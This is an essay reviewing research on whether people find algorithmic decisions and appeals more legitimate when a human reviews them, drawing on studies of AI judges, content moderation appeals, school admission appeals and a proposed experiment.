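Some people might still favor a program if it is faster. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article on how consumers feel about automated decisions, reports that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human in a range of scenarios, especially when the algorithm offered a practical advantage. These were first decisions rather than appeals, though, and someone may be happy to let a program decide because she assumes she can turn to a person if it goes wrong.

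### Wanting someone to persuade

People generally say they would rather have a human than an algorithm review an algorithm's decision. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people prefer a human because they want control over the process to improve their chances of winning, and they expect a human to be easier to influence than a program. This resembles Thibaut and Walker's account of why litigants want to present evidence.

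In an online study, Lyons and colleagues found that people who generally want more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also valued interacting with the reviewer, both to influence the result and to make sure the reviewer understood them. The link between wanting control and preferring human review is a correlation, so it may reflect other differences between people, such as how much they distrust companies. It also doesn't fully explain why most people prefer human reviewers.

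The theory does make a prediction that other experiments can test. Suppose that the policyholder guesses her chances of a reversal as follows.

| Reviewer | Reads only the file | Also hears her side |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 20% | 20% |
| Human | 15% | 35% |

On this theory, someone appealing a decision should prefer a program if she can't speak to the reviewer and a human if she can, because she thinks only a human will respond to what she says. A hearing should therefore matter more to her when the reviewer is human.

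A reviewer who is open to persuasion can consider evidence that the program had no field for. But the same openness may favour people who argue well over people with equally good claims who don't. Leventhal and colleagues listed consistency as a criterion for a fair procedure, and a bystander who reads about a stranger's appeal has less reason than the stranger to want a reviewer who can be persuaded. Preferences for human review among people who imagine their own case may therefore overstate how much a human reviewer makes the decision seem legitimate to the public.

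### Competence and integrity

People might also want a human because they expect one to do the job better. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how people see different kinds of decision maker. They first interviewed 21 people who rent their homes to holidaymakers and so might face a city's checks for illegal rentals. The interviewees paid attention to whether a human took part, what sort of model the city used and where its data came from.

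The researchers then varied these three features in a preregistered experiment with 223 participants. Each scenario described a municipality that would look for illegal rentals using either a fully automated system or a human and a system together. The model either followed rules or estimated probabilities, and its data were either public or not.

Only the presence of a human had a clear effect of its own. Participants thought that a human and the system together had more ability and benevolence than the system alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw more integrity in the combination. Those who saw more ability and integrity in the decision maker rated the process fairer, and these two perceptions, rather than benevolence, seem to account for the human's effect on fairness.

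If people value a human reviewer for ability, they may stop doing so once they learn that an insurer's reviewer has no training and only two minutes per file. Colorado's new law requires reviewers to have training and the authority to override the program, which are roughly the qualities that these participants seem to have valued.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that a human changes how people see the decision maker. Yurrita and colleagues randomly assigned whether a human was involved, but they could not randomly assign how able people thought the decision maker was, and people who already find a process fair may credit whoever runs it with more ability. The human in their study was also an employee who worked with a system on the original decision and did not hear appeals.

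In another exploratory result, participants who agreed with the rental policy tended to find the process fairer, and perceived integrity seems to explain part of this link. If the same holds for insurance, a policyholder who thinks her insurer should not be predicting how hard she will fight may distrust whoever applies that rule, even if it is a human.

Earlier experiments on adding a human produced mixed results. Yurrita and colleagues describe one by Nagtegaal in which, for complex tasks, people who saw both arrangements side by side rated a human working with an algorithm above a human alone, but the difference disappeared when each person saw only one. Studies that ask people to choose between a human and an algorithmic reviewer also put the two side by side. The policyholder gets one letter naming one kind of reviewer, so she may react less strongly to it than such choices suggest.

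### A hearing before an AI judge

None of these studies shows whether it helps to be heard by a machine. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested this with stories about John Smith, who always loses. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read one story, in which an arbitrator refused John a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court denied him bail, or a court gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision maker was a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent.

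Some respondents read that John could present his case in person, and others read that he had no hearing. In a hearing before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm also assessed his credibility and emotions. The judge's reasoning was either as easy to follow as a flowchart or too complex to describe in simple terms, a difference the researchers call interpretability. A second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair.

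| Change to the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an interpretable decision together raised the score by about as much as having an AI judge lowered it. An AI judge that offered both did not score significantly differently from a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. They suggest that a court could replace a human judge with an AI and make up for the loss with better procedure.

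The offset works only if the AI judge gets the improvements and the human judge doesn't. The regression for the second experiment gives the average rating for each kind of judge, with and without a hearing.

| | No hearing | Hearing | Benefit of the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 | 0.36 |
| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| Gap between human and AI | 0.52 | 0.65 | |

The gap between the human and AI judges was slightly wider when both held a hearing than when neither did. It narrows to 0.29 points if we compare an AI judge that held a hearing with a human judge who didn't. This comparison is realistic for many insurers, which may not offer human hearings because they would cost too much.

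The hearing helped both human and AI judges, and the difference between the two benefits was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that people don't regard a hearing before an AI as meaningless. It is less clear that people value it as much as a hearing before a human, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that two effects are equal. Chen and colleagues chose the size of the second experiment using data from the first, which showed a much larger difference between the benefits, so the second experiment was probably too small to detect a difference as small as 0.13 points.

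In both experiments, the estimated benefit of a hearing was smaller with an AI judge than with a human one, at 0.13 points instead of 0.47 in the first and 0.23 instead of 0.36 in the second. If we average the two differences, giving more weight to the more precise one, the benefit is about 0.17 points smaller with an AI judge, with a 95% interval from 0.35 points smaller to almost exactly zero difference. Averaged the same way, the benefit of the AI's hearing is a little over half that of the human's. Lyons, Miller and Velloso's theory predicts a smaller benefit for the AI, but the evidence for it is borderline, and people could have other reasons to think that a machine listens less well.

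Interpretability did not consistently help human judges more than AI judges. In the second experiment, it added 0.34 points for human judges and 0.26 for AI judges, but in the first it seemed to help AI judges more. An explanation of a program's decision is probably about as useful as an explanation of a person's.

The gap between human and AI judges was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. The variation among these gaps could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues treat the gap as consistent across the cases. But each case had only about 550 readers, so the experiment was probably too small to detect a moderate increase in the gap as the stakes rose.

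### Accuracy or empathy

People may want a human reviewer because they think only a human can understand what it is like to lose a claim. To see whether this explains the gap, Chen and colleagues also asked respondents how accurate they thought the judge was, whether the judge had considered all the facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to voice his arguments. They then estimated how much of the AI's disadvantage was due to each belief.

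| Belief about the judge | Share of the fairness gap |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John's opportunity to voice his arguments | 2.0% |

Respondents had read that both judges were highly accurate, but evidently believed this less about the algorithm. If doubts about accuracy and thoroughness cause much of the gap, it should shrink as people see programs perform well. The Delft experiment supports this explanation, because the human's effect on fairness there also seems to have come more from perceived ability than from kindness.

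These percentages need some caution. The method assumes that, apart from the characteristics it adjusts for, nothing influences both a person's beliefs about the judge and her fairness rating. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify this. They adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but other attitudes could influence both. Respondents also rated fairness before they answered the other questions, so someone who had just called the algorithm's procedure unfair might have given it a low score for accuracy to be consistent.

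There is also evidence that equal accuracy would not remove the preference for humans. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) compared human and algorithmic risk assessments with the same accuracy and the same bias against subgroups. How acceptable people found an assessment could still depend on whether a human or an algorithm made it. The two findings are compatible if people doubt an algorithm's accuracy even when it matches a human's. In that case, an insurer may have to do more than publish its reviewing program's success rate, because some customers won't believe the figure.

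Views may also have changed since these experiments. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before most people had held a long conversation with a chatbot. Someone who now talks to one every day might find a hearing before a program more natural, or might have learned that it can sound confident even when it has misunderstood her.

### What a program could take over from the reviewer

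John's hearing came before the decision, while the policyholder would get hers after a program had refused her claim. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that students put less value on having a say when it came late rather than early. She might also resent having to appeal to the same system that turned her down. But a program that reviews her claim with new receipts can reach a different answer. In the loan experiment, an appeal to the bank's own system did not score significantly worse than an appeal to an employee.

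That last result seems to conflict with the court experiment, in which a human judge who held no hearing scored 0.29 points higher than an AI judge who held one. The conflict may not be real, because only about 90 people read each version of the appeal in the loan experiment, which could easily have missed a difference that small.

It is therefore too strong to claim that people gain nothing from an appeal unless a human hears it. A losing decision seemed fairer to people when they had a hearing with an AI, and also when they got an explanation they could follow. Most of the evidence fits the weaker claim that a human reviewer adds something to a hearing or an explanation. In the court experiments, people thought better of human judges with or without a hearing, and in the hiring experiment, a human decision maker influenced job seekers more than an appeal did.

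It is still unknown how much a human reviewer adds to the perceived legitimacy of a refused insurance claim. The court and rental studies measured fairness, and both concerned original decisions by public authorities or arbitrators. They don't show how much of an appeal's benefit in Martin and Waldman's survey came from the reviewer being human.

The GDPR lists human intervention and the chance to express a point of view as separate rights. An insurer could provide one without the other, by having an employee recheck the file without hearing from the policyholder, or by letting her explain her case only to a program. The ratings suggest that people would notice if either were missing.

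People would have more trouble noticing when a hearing has no effect on the decision. Chen and colleagues warn that a designer could have an AI judge hold long hearings that don't affect its rulings, and that people might still find the judge fairer. A company could do the same with human reviewers, but a program can hold thousands of these hearings a day at almost no cost.

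## What happens to perceptions when people go through an appeal

A policyholder can't tell from a refusal letter whether the review board is only for show, but she may find out if she appeals. Unlike Martin and Waldman's respondents, someone who appeals has to work out what to say, collect documents and wait, and the board may still refuse her. By then she may think better or worse of the insurer than she did when she opened the letter.

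Some arithmetic shows how far the two reactions could diverge. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, bad outcomes averaged about −4 with no safeguard and 18 with an appeal. Suppose that people who appeal and win end up at 36, which is roughly the rating for a good outcome, and that people who appeal and lose end up at −10, because they have wasted weeks on it. The −10 is invented, and so is the assumption about winners. If *p* is the share of appeals that succeed, the average among people who appealed is:

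rating = 36p − 10(1 − p)

With a success rate of 20%, the average rating among people who appeal is −0.8, almost 19 points below the rating that the offer alone produced. The board would have to uphold about 61% of appeals to keep the average at 18. But if only one refused policyholder in 20 appeals, the average across all refused policyholders falls from 18 to about 17, and an insurer that surveyed its customers would hardly notice. Most people who use an appeal can therefore think badly of it even when it looks good to people who read about it.

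### Writing an appeal to a platform

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, went further than the vignette studies by having people write appeals. Their large online experiment concerned content moderation, in which social media companies remove posts and suspend accounts. Participants faced an unfavourable moderation decision, and the researchers compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. They measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the algorithmic decisions, and how much control participants felt they had.

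None of the appeal designs improved these perceptions over the baseline, which the researchers called surprising. The appeals may still have produced a small improvement that the experiment missed, but a benefit as large as the one in Martin and Waldman's surveys should have been easier to see.

The written appeals give some idea of what went wrong. People disputed the decision itself, but they also questioned the goal of moderating content, the use of automation, and the inconsistency of the whole system. Restoring one post doesn't address those broader complaints. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), a later study of appeals on Reddit, adds details about the same experiment. When participants had space to explain themselves, they defended their behaviour and gave context, and many asked for a human to review the case. Many also didn't know what to say or how to persuade a moderator.

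Atreja and colleagues also point out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the result stayed unfavourable whatever participants wrote. They thought this was a reason to test appeals again in a real setting.

By contrast, Vaccaro's doctoral dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), found that settings that supposedly let users control their news feeds made them more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. Users probably have trouble noticing that a setting is broken, because the feed looks plausible either way. An appeal that does nothing is much easier to notice, because the post is still missing.

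### Why the vignette studies found the opposite

The moderation experiment differs in several ways from the two studies that found the clearest benefit in ratings.

| | Martin and Waldman | Loan experiment | Moderation experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | A stranger | Kim | The participant, in an imagined case |
| What participants did | Read about an appeal | Read about an appeal | Wrote an appeal, if they had one |
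| Result of the appeal | Not stated | Not stated | The decision stayed unfavourable |
| What they rated | Legitimacy of a decision | Fairness of the process | Fairness, accountability, trustworthiness and control |
| Benefit of the appeal | Large after a bad outcome | Large | None detected |

The choice of measures only partly explains the results. Trustworthiness is partly an opinion about the company, and a single appeal may not change an opinion formed over years of using Facebook. But an appeal should easily improve perceptions of control and accountability, since it exists to give people some control over a decision and to make someone answer for it. In the loan experiment, the appeal had its largest effect on a closely related item, whether the decision could be corrected. If participants in the moderation experiment felt no more in control with an appeal than without one, they probably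 didn't believe that the appeal gave them any control.

The participant's role matters too, but people can still value appeals when they are the ones affected. The job seekers Wang and colleagues surveyed also imagined their own cases, and they preferred employers that offered a re-review. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) describes a case with real stakes. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set British students' final grades because the pandemic had stopped them from sitting exams. One of the main criticisms was that students had no way to appeal. The authorities dropped the algorithm after protests, but students also suspected it of discriminating by social class, so it's unclear how much the missing appeal contributed.

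The result of the appeal is a more plausible explanation. Readers of a vignette can imagine that the review board will correct the decision, but participants in the moderation experiment appealed without success. Futility can't be the whole explanation, though, because students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment valued being able to comment even when it was too late to affect the decision.

The remaining difference is trust. The students had no particular reason to distrust the experimenter, whereas many people who appeal to a platform are already convinced that the company will do as it likes. The title of the moderation study is a quotation expressing that view. Martin and Waldman's results don't help much here because they published no separate estimate for their stories about removed videos.

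The most plausible reading is that a failed appeal does the most damage when people already distrusted the organisation, because it confirms what they thought. This is a guess, since none of these studies varied both trust and the result of an appeal. If it is right, studies should find that a failed appeal to a well-regarded public body does less harm than one to Facebook.

### When having a say makes things worse

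In 1979, Robert Folger and three co-authors reported that people who had voiced an opinion about unfair treatment could end up more dissatisfied than people who had no say. This happened when they learned that others also thought the result unfair. Researchers call it the frustration effect. The arithmetic above represents this effect with the assumption that people who appeal and lose end up at −10, below the −4 for people with no appeal.

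Later researchers found the effect much less often than the benefit of voice. Lind and Tyler, reviewing the field in 1988, thought it appeared mainly where people had some other reason to doubt the procedure. Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that the risk is greater when the decision maker gains from a refusal, as an employer does when it sets pay. A judge in a dispute between neighbours has no such interest, but an insurer that reviews its own refusals does, and so does a platform that would have to pay more staff to moderate more carefully.

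The moderation experiment's main finding is that appeals failed to improve perceptions, not that they worsened them, so it is not a clear example of the frustration effect. Some participants may have liked having a say while others resented being ignored, and the two reactions could have cancelled out in the average.

Social media also makes it easy to discover that other people share a grievance, which was the condition in Folger's experiment. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, recount how Facebook's algorithms suspended Native American users with surnames such as Lone Hill because the names looked false. Many appealed, but the company did not change the automated system until the community went to the press. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back and was still angry, because he knew the same thing was happening to others. A successful appeal can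 evidently leave a person no more willing to accept the system.

The same researchers held nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had harmed, including artists and racial minorities. Participants wanted clearer communication, more compassion and a role in decisions for people like themselves. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports related requests from 21 people interviewed about a city's checks for illegal holiday rentals. They wanted to talk to officials to make sense of the decision, to get help with their challenge from the city and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible.

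Yurrita and colleagues warn that an appeal process designed without regard to such needs may not improve perceived legitimacy. Their interviews provide ideas to try but no evidence that those ideas would work, because Amsterdam had not put the program into use and nobody in the study went through an appeal.

Real appeals give some evidence of what people think. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) examines messages from Wikipedia editors whom moderators had temporarily blocked. Of the editors it compares, about 45% broke the rules again and 55% reformed. Reoffending was less common among those who apologised and moderately more common among those who called the block unfair, though the second difference was borderline (p = 0.053). Editors who already meant to carry on may have been more likely to complain. Humans rather than algorithms imposed these blocks. The messages were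 also written before the moderators had answered, so they aren't evidence of how a granted or rejected appeal affects a person's opinion.

### How many families win a school appeal

School admissions in England show how often people who appeal are refused again. Parents rank schools, and a central algorithm assigns places according to the schools' priorities. A family can then appeal for free to an independent panel for each school that turned their child down.

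Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026), in *School Choice with Appeals*, give the figures for admissions at the start of the 2024/25 school year.

| | Appeals lodged | Share of heard appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | 14,584 | 17.7% |
| Secondary schools | 37,289 | 19.9% |

About four out of five appeals that reached a hearing therefore ended in another refusal. If people gave the invented ratings from the start of this section, a success rate this low would leave those who appealed far less satisfied than those who had only read about the appeal. The statistics don't include what these families thought, so this can't be confirmed from them.

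The success rate depends heavily on what the panel may consider. In England, the panel must uphold an appeal if the child would have been given a place had the rules been lawful and correctly applied. Otherwise it weighs the family's reasons against the harm an extra pupil would do to the school. Many successful appeals may therefore involve no mistake by the algorithm. A stricter test applies to the first three years of primary school when an extra child would push a class over the legal limit of 30. Only 9.7% of appeals for those classes succeeded, compared with 28.3% for other primary classes.

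Location made an even larger difference. In Sunderland, panels upheld 39 of 41 secondary appeals, while in some other areas they upheld none. Cerrone and colleagues think the variation suggests that local authorities interpret the national code differently. A family that loses elsewhere and learns about Sunderland has good reason to resent the process as well as the result.

The English figures give the number of appeals but not the share of refused families who appeal. Older data from New York City's high school admissions give a rough idea. In 2003/04, about 5,100 of 90,000 applicants appealed (5.7%), and about half of them succeeded.

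### Platform appeals in Europe

The role of an algorithm is much harder to establish on social media. The EU's Digital Services Act allows users to take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, says in *New EU Digital Right* that it offers a free human review of decisions by Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and several other platforms. Its rules, set out in *Resolving disputes on social media*, cover removals and suspensions from the previous six months and allow up to 180 days for a complex dispute. By then, someone who earns a living through a suspended account may have had to find other work.

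The Centre says that platforms often don't cooperate. Melnychenko's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal* cites a BBC account of the Centre's report, according to which Meta supplied evidence in fewer than 100 of 4,600 cases (about 2%) of possibly wrongful suspension from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Across more than 10,000 requests, platforms failed to provide the relevant content 72% of the time. These figures are second-hand and come from one party to the disagreement. If they are accurate, a human reviewer outside the company often has nothing to review, which is very different from the careful board that a survey respondent might imagine.

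They also don't show how many of the suspensions were automated. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* alleges that automated systems permanently disable many ordinary users' accounts without a clear explanation or a meaningful chance to appeal to a human. Users can seldom check this claim, which comes from a policy submission. The Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* sides with Meta in a case about a disabled account, but recommends telling users whether and how AI was used in a review or a penalty. Without that information, a suspended user may blame an algorithm for an employee's decision, or the reverse.

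### Who gets as far as a decision

Counts of appeals and reversals show how often people appeal and how often they succeed, but they don't measure perceived legitimacy. Reversal rates also don't show how accurate a platform's decisions are overall, because people who appeal are not a random sample. *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for platform staff, explains that users who appeal usually believe sincerely that they did nothing wrong and care about the result. A platform that reverses half of its appealed decisions could still be right in the great majority of all its decisions.

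The selection also differs between groups. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of algorithmic property-tax assessment, found that owners in neighbourhoods with more minority residents appealed less often but won somewhat larger reductions when they did. Despite the lower appeal rate, the reform's estimated gains in equality between neighbourhoods were about the same after the appeals as before. Owners who appeal may be those with the most obvious overcharges, so a survey of them would be poor evidence of how other owners regard their tax bills.

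When appealing takes more effort, the people who appeal are a more selected group, as Atreja and colleagues showed in a four-month field experiment on a Reddit forum with over 29 million members. Volunteer moderators there ban people who break the rules, and banned users can appeal. The researchers randomly assigned these users either to the usual process, in which they send a message, or to a new one, in which a bot first asked them to fill in a form. Users had to name the rule they had broken, explain their behaviour and say what they would do differently. Moderators saw the appeal only once the form was complete.

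About 70% of users in the new process gave up. Moderators still granted roughly the same number of appeals in both groups, and the form kept them from seeing 91.3% of the abusive messages in the new process. The researchers concluded that the extra work mostly discouraged people who weren't serious. Some of those who gave up may still have had a good case. In an earlier trial of the form, 11 of the 34 users who completed it said they didn't know why they had been banned, and such users may be especially likely to give up.

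The forum study comes close to what research on legitimacy needs, because the bans were real and banned users were randomly assigned an easier or harder way to appeal. But the researchers wanted to reduce the moderators' workload, and they compared the two groups on the number of appeals, the abuse in them, the decisions and the moderators' replies. They didn't compare how legitimate the groups considered their bans. The original decisions also came from human moderators rather than a program.

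### An experiment with real appeals

In a laboratory experiment with 1,022 participants, Cerrone and colleagues assigned school places by different methods and varied whether participants could appeal. Under one method, an applicant rejected by her first choice may find her second choice already full, so many people don't rank schools honestly. When participants could appeal, the share who ranked schools honestly rose from 28% to 39%. About 60% of the resulting improvement in placements came from the initial assignment, before anyone had won an appeal.

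So an appeal can change what people do just by being available, which is some support for considering the offer of an appeal as well as the experience of going through one. Participants also used appeals poorly, filing many that couldn't succeed and failing to file about three in ten that were certain to. But the researchers measured rankings, placements and appeals, not how legitimate participants found the assignment.

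A study that combined these strengths would give people something real to lose, decide by chance who can appeal and who wins, and measure perceived legitimacy throughout. For example, a program could award $50 prizes for short essays. Researchers would ask every rejected entrant how legitimate the rejection seems and whether she would appeal if allowed. They would then offer an appeal to a random half and ask about legitimacy again, both before and after the appeal results.

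Researchers need to ask participants beforehand whether they would appeal. People who appeal are probably angrier than people who don't, so comparing the two groups after the results would mix the effect of appealing with the effect of their anger. Asking beforehand shows who in the group that never gets the offer would have appealed.

| Comparison, among entrants who say they would appeal | What it measures |
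|---|---|
| Offered an appeal or not, before anyone files | The effect of the offer |
| Assigned to lose an appeal, or never offered one | The frustration effect, if the first group gives lower ratings |
| Assigned to win an appeal, or given the prize later without one | What the appeal adds to the money |

Some entrants who say they would appeal won't file one. To deal with this, the researchers should randomly assign each person in advance to win or lose if she files, and then compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who never filed. This will make the differences smaller than the effect on people who went through an appeal, but it will keep the groups comparable.

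Researchers should not reject valid insurance claims at random. Even in an essay contest, they would have to randomise only the borderline entries and pay everyone the prize after the last questionnaire. School appeals might avoid this problem. If an area assigned families to panels at random, and some panels were more lenient than others, chance would decide some of the results without researchers intervening. They would only have to survey the families before and after the appeals.

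Such a study would also have to be large. If half of rejected entrants are offered an appeal, 10% of those accept and half of those who appeal are assigned to lose, only 25 of every 1,000 rejected entrants could show the frustration effect. Getting 200 such people would take 8,000 rejected entrants, compared with about 500 respondents for each of Martin and Waldman's surveys.
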